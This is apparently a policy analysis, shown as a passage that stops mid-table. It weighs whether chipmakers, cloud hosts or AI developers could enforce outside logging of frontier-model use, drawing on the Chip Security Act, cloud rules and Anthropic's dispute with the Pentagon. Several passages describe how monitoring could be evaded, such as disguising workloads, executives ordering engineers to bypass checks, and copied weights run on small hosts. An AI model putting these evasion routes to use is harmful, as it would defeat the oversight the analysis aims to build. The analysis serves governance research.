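The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which added urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, senators were expected to add the bill and two others on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Jim Banks' office. It was still under negotiation in November,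 with the final text due in December.

Checking a chip's location is probably feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster supports the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. However, the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed that the technology was available, and Google reportedly already tracks its TPUs in a similar way, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* noted.

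Even if Congress passes the bill, it will do little for access logging. It covers chips in foreign countries, so it wouldn't reach an American developer's data centre in Texas. The audits it allows are also weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so a smuggler could move the evidence before an inspector arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and predictable audits of access logs would have the same weakness.

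Lawmakers have already seen that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. At Huang's hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott complained of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Those chips could all pass a location check. The Commerce Department has responded with separate remote-access rules for cloud services.

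### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia has become more willing to monitor its chips since 2025, mostly while under pressure from the US government. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control agency.

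The new requirement shows that Nvidia can impose monitoring on some customers without a law. But Nvidia chose relatively small foreign companies, and it hasn't announced the same requirement for the American companies that buy the most chips. The Fleet Intelligence software covers just over 100,000 data-centre chips, while Broadcom shipped about eight times as many TPUs in one quarter. The software identifies chips but doesn't identify the people using them.

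Nvidia could write access logging into its sales contracts, much as card networks require companies to log access to card data. A buyer would have to send its access records to an outside log and make its own customers do the same. Nvidia would refuse the next order from any buyer that broke the rule, using its control over future supply instead of a kill switch. However, Nvidia would depend on others to discover unlogged use, and it would have to be willing to lose one of its largest customers if they found it.

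### How chipmakers measure up

Nvidia is the most plausible chipmaker to act as an enforcer because it has the most customers and isn't a leading frontier developer. The table applies the six conditions for an enforcer to two enforcement methods, refusing future sales and requiring an operating licence.

| Condition | Refusing future sales | Operating licence on each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Stands where the use happens | Not met. The sale may come years before the use. | Partly met. The chip runs the model but can't identify the user. |
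| Can check cheaply for a log entry | Not met. Nvidia would need inspections or reports from others. | Partly met. Checking a licence is cheap, but checking that every session was logged is not. |
| Can refuse | Met for new chips, as with Megaspeed. | Possible in principle, but Nvidia opposes it and Congress isn't requiring it. |
| Refusing costs it little | Not met for the largest buyers. | Not met. Foreign sales would suffer, and a mistake could stop honest data centres. |
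| Those it polices have no exit | Partly met for companies that need many new chips. Not met for a small group that already has some. | Not met for years, because of older chips and rival suppliers. |
| Is not itself the party being logged | Mostly met by Nvidia. Not met by Google, which makes both TPUs and frontier models. | The same, unless an independent body issues the licences. |

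## Could cloud hosts enforce it?

A chipmaker gives up control of a chip when it sells it, but a cloud host keeps its chips in its own buildings and rents out access to them. If a customer breaks the rules, the host can cut off the machines the customer is currently using. So hosts look better placed than chipmakers to refuse unlogged use. Their main weakness is knowing little about what their customers run, because privacy is part of what customers pay for.

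### The 2024 proposal

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest early case for using hosts this way. In 2023, two of these researchers had already proposed identity checks for the largest cloud customers. The paper compares a host to an airline, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding. A host would protect AI models from theft, keep records of its customers' computing, verify what developers tell regulators, and restrict or cut off developers that break the rules.

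They were mostly thinking about training, the very large computing job that produces a new model. Hosts have a harder time seeing who uses the model afterwards. The table shows what hosts can see, based on the paper's interviews with cloud companies and review of their privacy policies.

| Information | Does the host have it? | What it reveals about access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Which company is renting, but rarely which employee is using the model |
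| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Usually | Whether the chips are probably training a model or running one |
| Code, data and the model itself | No, by design | Which model is running and whether it has safeguards |

Researchers have trained software to guess what a machine is doing from measurements like those in the third row. It could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy on data from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also think even a 5% error rate may be too high if false alarms go to a regulator.

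Customers could also disguise their work. This would make a training run less efficient, which matters when the run costs tens of millions of dollars. A few people using a finished model would lose almost nothing by disguising their use. They might not even need to, since the host would expect an AI company's machines to be running models. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using computing power equal to about 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If an executive's private copy of a model needed 100 of those chips, it would take up less than 0.01% of the total.

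A host's power to refuse service is similarly coarse. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible", and hosts already do this. But Heim and colleagues found that a host could not block a single model without looking at the customer's code or data. To stop one unlogged session, a host might have to shut down the customer's entire service, which it would be very reluctant to do.

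### Checking the software without reading the data

The paper's most promising answer to this is confidential computing. Many recent processors, including the H100, can run software in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't look into. The processor can also sign a statement about which software is inside. A host might use this to enforce logging as follows:

1. An independent auditor examines the developer's software for running models, confirms that it sends an entry to an outside log before each session, and publishes the software's fingerprint.
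2. When a rented machine starts, its processor measures the software and signs the resulting fingerprint.
3. The host compares the two fingerprints without seeing any prompts or model weights.
4. If they differ, the host disconnects the machine from the network.

A host could do the last step on almost any machine it rents out, because it controls the network even when the customer controls all the software on the machine. It could also isolate one machine instead of cutting off the customer's whole service.

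In 2024, though, nobody had fully tested these techniques in commercial use. The auditor would face the same problems as a body that issues chip licences. Developers also need machines for experiments, where staff run unapproved code all day. If the host exempted those machines, an executive could use one. If it didn't, the rule would slow the developer's research and give the developer a good reason to find another host.

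### US rules since 2024

When Heim and colleagues wrote their paper, the US government was starting to give hosts some of these duties. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make American hosts identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a very large model, and Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to American developers of frontier models, since their models could be dangerous too.

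President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the proposal. An order from his first term had also called for identifying foreign cloud customers, so some legal basis remained. But the government shifted its main effort to export controls on chips.

That effort also changed direction. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

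The same November rule is the first to deal directly with renting chips from abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It took effect on November 19, and public comments are open until January 19, 2027. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

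"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 H100s. The limit covers all data centres that work together as one, so a host can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among linked sites. Hosts already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

To comply, a host has to know who ultimately owns each large customer and how much computing power that customer can use. Heim and colleagues said hosts could find out both without reading anyone's data. The rule doesn't depend on which model a customer runs or which employee runs it, and it doesn't apply to an American developer using an American host.

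Congress is considering a weaker measure on reporting. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let hosts voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said it would give companies the "legal clarity" they need to report. That suggests hosts now worry that reporting a customer could break the law. Even without that worry, a host could choose not to report a customer it didn't want to lose.

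### Who owns the computers?

The cloud market is concentrated, but less so than the supply of chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier.

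Those figures cover every kind of cloud computing, including ordinary websites and databases. Ownership of AI computing power is a better guide to who could enforce access logging. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of it, and Google holds about a quarter of what has been sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. But much of the five companies' computing power isn't for rent. Meta has no cloud business, and Google uses a large part of its chips for search, advertising and its AI models.

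The next table shows how much computing power the five leading American developers were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents. The amounts are Epoch AI's median estimates and are quite uncertain. For Google DeepMind, for example, the range is about 1 million to 2.5 million. The information on suppliers comes mostly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Computing power used | Main suppliers |
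|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power and account for about 48% of the total across the five developers. The other three mostly use machines that they or their parent companies own. Even if every commercial host enforced logging perfectly on its outside customers, the rule would not cover about half of the five developers' computing power.

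The clearest example is Colossus 2, an AI data centre owned by SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026. Epoch AI ranked it as the largest in operation in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment. When SpaceX's staff use one of the company's own models there, no outside host is involved. SpaceX could log every session, but nobody else could turn off the machines if it didn't.

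Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem. They argue that a developer shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal, and suggest protection for whistleblowers and direct inspections by regulators where the host and the developer are the same company. These are sensible ideas, but inspections would make the regulator the enforcer rather than the host.

Developers that rent today may also leave. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly interested in owning more of their computing power, and that Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's chips in 2026. A strict logging rule would give them another reason to own their hardware. But building a data centre takes years and billions of dollars, so a host's threat would remain mostly effective for a while.

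An insider who has copied a model's weights can run it on a few hundred chips rented from a small host, perhaps in another country. Heim and colleagues argue that this kind of evasion is difficult when training a model, because each new generation needs about ten times the computing power of the last. A developer trying to stay under a limit set just above today's models would have to split the work among more than ten hosts. This difficulty doesn't protect a finished model, since one small host is enough to run it. Synergy's ranking includes about 20 cloud companies with at least 1% of the market. If each independently had a 99% chance of enforcing the rule, the chance that all 20 did would be only about 82%.

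### Hosts as investors, suppliers and rivals

Even when the host and the developer are separate companies, they usually have financial ties. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. If one of these hosts cut off its developer, it would lose a customer and damage its own investment. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit when the developer moves quickly. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, began an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024.

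The revenue at stake would be enough to make a cloud host hesitate to enforce logging. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. That is $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 7% of what the world's businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, although the two figures aren't exactly comparable. Few of a certificate authority's customers mattered that much to Google when Chrome began rejecting unlogged certificates. A host that depends on OpenAI for its growth would probably accept almost any explanation for a gap in a log.

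Rivalry creates the opposite danger. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, but its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. SpaceX rents computing power to both companies and develops its own models. If SpaceX shut off some of Anthropic's machines over a missing log entry, Anthropic's customers might move to SpaceX's models. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether SpaceX was protecting the public or hurting a competitor, and Anthropic would have good reason to resist giving SpaceX the power to decide when to shut off its machines.

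Google faces both pressures. It benefits as an investor if Anthropic does well, and as a developer if Anthropic's models become unavailable. It might enforce a logging rule leniently or harshly depending on which interest was stronger that year, when the rule has to apply to everyone in the same way. Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep hosts independent of their customers, and perhaps limits on the closest partnerships under competition law.

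One of these ties might help. The largest cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. In these services, the host runs the model for the customer, so it knows which account is using which model and could refuse any request without a log entry. This is the closest a host comes to Chrome's position. But these services are for paying customers, and a developer's own staff don't need them. They also accounted for at most about 5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

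### When Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

A cloud host has refused a powerful customer at least once, when Microsoft disabled services for Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency. The unit began using Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2022 to store and process intercepted communications, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft Disables Cloud Services for Israeli Intel Unit Citing Surveillance Misuse*. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* reports that the Israeli military collected the calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank with its own equipment, kept them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI.

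Journalists found this before Microsoft did. Early in 2025, The Associated Press and The Guardian reported on the Israeli military's use of Azure during the war in Gaza. That May, Microsoft (2025) said its review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people there. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli military did on other companies' clouds.

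On August 6, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published an investigation of the stored calls. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm. The company said its standard terms of service prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft employees were also protesting, and some activists held a sit-in at the office of the company's president, Brad Smith.

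Smith announced the result on September 25. He told employees that Microsoft did not read the customer's files, because it had promised its customers privacy. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's business records, such as internal documents and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* quotes Smith as saying that this included the ministry's "consumption of Azure storage capacity in the Netherlands and the use of AI services".

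Microsoft then disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the unit was using but kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military. The protest group No Azure for Apartheid said Microsoft had disabled a small subset of services for a single unit, according to a Verge article reposted by TechYes.

By then the unit had apparently moved its data. The Guardian reported that the calls had left the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and its intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this, so the data's destination is uncertain. If the report is right, the refusal inconvenienced the unit but probably didn't end the surveillance, and the unit had time to leave because the accusation became public weeks before Microsoft acted.

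Microsoft presumably had billing records for the Dutch storage all along. Those records didn't show that anything was wrong, because a government storing a lot of data looks like any other large customer. Once reporters had explained what the data was, the same records helped confirm their account. A host's records could help investigate unlogged AI use in the same way, after a whistleblower or journalist had raised the alarm. They are much less likely to reveal it without such a tip, and someone using a model privately would leave a smaller trace than years of recorded phone calls.

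Smith defended the decision by saying that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" and so, like any company, chooses what to sell, according to Neowin's *Microsoft cuts cloud services to Israeli Defence Ministry unit following surveillance review*. Microsoft did refuse a state, and this doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. Haranas reports that Azure's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 48% higher than a year earlier, although demand for AI would have hidden a far larger loss than one military unit's business.

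But the customer was a foreign ministry buying a limited service, and public pressure favoured refusal. Microsoft would find it much harder to refuse the US government, which can issue it secret legal orders. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the government used foreign-intelligence powers to demand data from more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. An American host that refused to let American officials use a frontier model without a log would be refusing its own regulator, which is often also one of its largest customers.

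### How hosts measure up

Hosts do better than chipmakers on being present and being able to act, but only when the developer is a separate company.

| Condition | Host renting to a separate developer | Developer with its own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stands where the use happens | Met. The model runs on the host's machines. | Met, but only by the developer itself. |
| Can check cheaply for a log entry | Not met. The host can't see the model or the user. Confidential computing might change this. | Not met by any outsider. |
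| Can refuse | Mostly met. It can cut off an account at once, but can't yet single out an unlogged model. | Not met. No outside host is involved. |
| Refusing costs it little | Met for small customers. Not met for OpenAI or Anthropic. | Not met. It would be shutting down its own work. |
| Those it polices have no exit | Partly met for a developer that needs a million chips. Not met for an insider who needs a hundred. | Not met. Owning the data centre is the exit. |
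| Is not itself the party being logged | Met in form, but investments and rivalry weaken it. | Not met. |

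## Could a few AI developers enforce it?

A developer knows which of its models answers each request and which account sent it, information that chipmakers and cloud hosts mostly lack. It could use this information to log access by its customers or by its own staff and leaders. Several developers could also enforce a logging rule on one another. These three arrangements have very different chances of working.

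### Logging customers

Most customers use a frontier model by sending requests to machines that the developer controls. The developer could keep the model from answering until an outside log returns a signed receipt. The developer can also match receipts to sessions easily, because it issues the accounts and chooses which models each account can use.

However, thousands of employees at a large company may use AI through a single account, so the developer would have to make the company pass on each employee's name and purpose, and would usually have to trust that information.

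Developers sometimes turn away valuable customers. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writes that Anthropic, which he runs, gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is the company's own and comes from a statement defending its record on national security. Refusing a typical customer who won't accept logging would cost far less, and few honest customers would leave over logs much like the billing records developers already keep.

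A developer has the most leverage over customers who get a model before the public does. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos model to selected organisations for defensive security work. Customers with early access can't get the same model elsewhere, so the developer could make logging a condition of access. But some are powerful enough to punish a developer that refuses them.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

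In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense about what the military could use Anthropic's models for. The dispute wasn't about logging, but no other case comes as close to testing whether a developer can enforce its rules on such a powerful customer.

#### The terms

The military had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance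 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the military operates within the law. Amodei accepted that private companies don't make military decisions, so the two sides disagreed partly over whether writing a limit into a contract amounts to making a military decision.

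#### The government's response

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Amodei pointed out, Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

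Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology but gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts.

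#### What rivals did

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clause, which allows use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, and a third against high-stakes automated decisions. It argues that its agreement protects them better because its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI controls, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. A few days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language against deliberately surveilling Americans. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

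Google conceded more in April. Its contract gives it no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

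By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had learned that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible" and had deliberately included open-source suppliers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

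The Pentagon found another supplier for its general needs within hours, but it had more trouble doing without Anthropic altogether. Axios reported that it was still using the company's models in late April, while the two were in court. News reports cited by the district court said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos by then. A developer with a clearly better model seems to keep some leverage even over a government that has publicly banned it.

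#### The courts

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its powers under the first law. The Pentagon had justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but by the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked the access to do so. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier but could not punish one for criticising it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was expected to appeal.

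On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law. It ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. The California ruling remained in effect.

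On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because the court had reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

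Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars because of its refusal. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, calling the potential loss a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic's share prospectus later warned investors that the government's actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company survived, but a smaller developer might not have been able to afford two lawsuits and the loss of government work.

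#### Does the lesson apply to logging?

Under a logging rule, the military could still use the model for anything lawful, so it would be giving up less than Anthropic asked it to. Hegseth's main complaint, that a company was trying to control operations, would be weaker. The Pentagon would have a new objection, though, because an outside log of classified work could reveal secrets. Hashing the entries would hide their contents, but an adversary might still learn something from the number and timing of sessions.

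The appeals court's reasoning is a more serious problem. If restrictions that Anthropic had openly disclosed could make Claude seem unreliable in an operation, a model that stops answering when a log entry is missing could seem unreliable too. A developer that enforced logging on the Pentagon might face the same designation, and under the September ruling it might lose in court.

The case also shows that a developer's power to enforce logging depends heavily on where the model runs. The district court found that Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, enforce its usage policy technically or shut down a model it had already delivered. Claude Gov had a feature that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. Its only real power was to refuse the contract, much as a chipmaker can refuse a sale. OpenAI says it can check for itself whether the military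 crosses its red lines because it keeps its models in the cloud. If that's true, it could also check for log entries. A developer that wants to enforce logging on a government should therefore avoid handing over a copy of the model.

### Logging its own staff and leaders

A developer could also require a receipt from an outside log for its employees' sessions. It has good reasons of its own to do so, because employees can steal model weights or sabotage training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends programmes to detect such insiders. The Forum is a non-profit supported by the leading developers.

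These programmes are designed for an employee who acts against the company. They fit a chief executive badly, because he has authority over the people who would enforce logging on him. If the software blocks his session, he can tell an engineer to build a way around it, or ask for a copy of the model on a research machine where the check doesn't run.

The engineer might refuse or tell somebody. AI companies' staff have criticised their employers' decisions in public. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon in March, and Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage" under its contract. But Google kept the contract. These employees were also objecting to decisions that were public knowledge, whereas perhaps two or three people would know about an executive's private session, and the executive could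 choose them.

Internal logging is still worth having. It would probably deter most employees, and an executive would need at least one accomplice to avoid it. It would also give outside auditors more to examine. But the developer's leaders could weaken or end it at any time, so it can't constrain them the way Chrome constrained certificate authorities.

### Could developers police one another?

If Anthropic enforced the rule on OpenAI and OpenAI enforced it on Google, no developer would be judging its own chief executive. For this to work, each developer would have to find out what the others were doing and be able to withhold something they needed.

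#### What the Frontier Model Forum has agreed

The Forum is the obvious place for such an arrangement. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include SpaceX or any Chinese developer.

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers vulnerabilities (such as ways to get around a model's safeguards), threats, and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The sharing is voluntary, and members' lawyers helped the Forum define its scope.

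None of these categories includes records of who uses a member's own models. The closest is threats, which covers attempts at "unauthorized access". An executive using his company's model is usually authorised, so a member could follow the agreement without ever reporting his use. The members' advice on insiders is only a recommendation. Four of them have gone somewhat further by giving the evaluator METR access to their best internal models, which shows that rivals can accept the same outside examiner. However, METR was assessing risk, and no member was enforcing a rule against another.

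#### What could one developer withhold?

The Forum's members could stop sharing security information with a developer that didn't log. This would hurt the developer a little, since it would learn of some attacks later. But it would be a strange punishment, because the developer's models would become easier to misuse and its customers would bear much of the harm. The remaining members would also lose any information the excluded developer might have shared, including warnings of attacks that may work against their own models.

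They could exclude it from the Forum and from joint work on standards. SpaceX's experience suggests that a developer can manage without membership. SpaceX wasn't among the six in June, but the Pentagon had signed an agreement with it a month earlier.

A developer could also refuse to sell a rival access to its models. A company that had fallen behind might miss them, especially for programming, but a frontier developer has comparable models of its own. Cutting off computing power, which Google and SpaceX both supply to Anthropic, would be a much stronger sanction. But most developers aren't cloud hosts, so they don't have that leverage.

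Finally, developers could publicly refuse to vouch for a rival's logs. Buyers might pay attention if every other developer did so, but criticism from a single competitor is easy to dismiss as self-interest. In February, according to the news article described by the district court, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. OpenAI kept its agreement and was among the eight companies the Pentagon announced in May.

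Even a strong sanction would be useless without a way to discover violations. Anthropic can't see who uses OpenAI's internal models. It might learn of an unlogged session from a journalist or an employee who changed jobs, but only after the session was over. An auditor could report to all the developers, but no auditor can yet certify that a company's log is complete.

The developers' incentives also differ from Google's in Certificate Transparency. Google wanted certificates logged and mostly sold other things, so a strict rule did little harm to its business. The leaders of AI companies would be enforcing a rule that also restricts them, and they might quietly agree not to check each other very closely. Rivalry makes such an agreement less likely, because a company that exposed a competitor might win its customers. But it also gives companies a reason to exaggerate their accusations.

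#### Would a joint refusal be legal?

Competition law generally allows a company to choose on its own whom to deal with, but it restricts competitors much more when they make that choice together. Google acted alone when it decided which certificates Chrome would accept. If six AI developers agreed to cut off a seventh, US courts could treat the agreement as a group boycott, which may violate the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

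A good motive does not by itself make a group boycott legal. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, saying they were stopping a kind of theft. The US Supreme Court ruled against them and said the boycott would have been unjustified even if every state's law had treated the copying as a wrong. AI developers who boycotted a rival for not keeping logs would have an even weaker excuse, because no law requires those logs.

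The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), which concerned a group of shops that bought supplies together and had expelled a member. It held that such an expulsion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or exclusive control of something its rivals need to compete. Otherwise, a court has to weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The developers could probably exclude a rival from something it doesn't need, such as a discussion group, with modest legal risk, but a sanction that hurt the rival more would be more likely to break the law.

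Legislation could change this. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to two outside firms, without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. The exchange lost. The Court accepted that the exchange's duty under securities law to police its members could justify some collective discipline, but not without a fair procedure. A law that required access logs, and specified how developers should deal with a company that didn't keep them, would make a joint refusal easier to defend in court. European Union law also restricts agreements between competitors, but exempts some whose benefits reach consumers.

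Without such a law, it would be safer for the companies to agree on a common log format, let an independent body publish who follows it, and each decide separately how to treat those that don't. This would be lawful in most circumstances, but a company acting alone would again have very little to withhold.

### Leaving through open-weight models

A customer who dislikes one developer's logging rule can try another developer, as the Pentagon did, or download an open-weight model, whose weights are public. The model's developer can't see a downloaded copy or turn it off, and whoever runs the copy can leave out the logging.

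The best open-weight models are now good enough to make this a serious option. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on November 4. Such models are some months behind the leading closed ones, but someone who wants unlogged help breaking into an ordinary company's network may not need anything better.

This weakens a rule meant to catch every harmful use, but it matters less if the aim is to stop a few people from using AI to gain power over everyone else. They would need an advantage over their opponents, and a model that anyone can download doesn't give them one. A government agency defending its network can run Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as an attacker can. An executive with the only copy of a stronger model does have an advantage, because nobody else has been able to prepare for what it can do. When AI is improving quickly, even a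 few months' lead could be a large advantage.

Open-weight models could still give one group an advantage over others in two ways. A group with far more computing power than its opponents could run many more copies of the same public model. The developer also has sole access to the model before publishing it. Moonshot's leaders could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro privately before November 4, just as American executives can use their companies' unreleased models.

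### Verdict on the six conditions

| Condition | Logging customers | Logging its own staff and leaders | Developers policing one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands where the use happens | Met if the model runs on machines the developer controls. Not met for a delivered copy such as Claude Gov. | Met. | Not met. No developer can see another's internal use. |
| Can check cheaply for a log entry | Mostly met. The developer knows the account and model, but not always the person or purpose. | Met for ordinary staff. Leaders can order a way around the check. | Not met. Developers would depend on leaks or auditors. |
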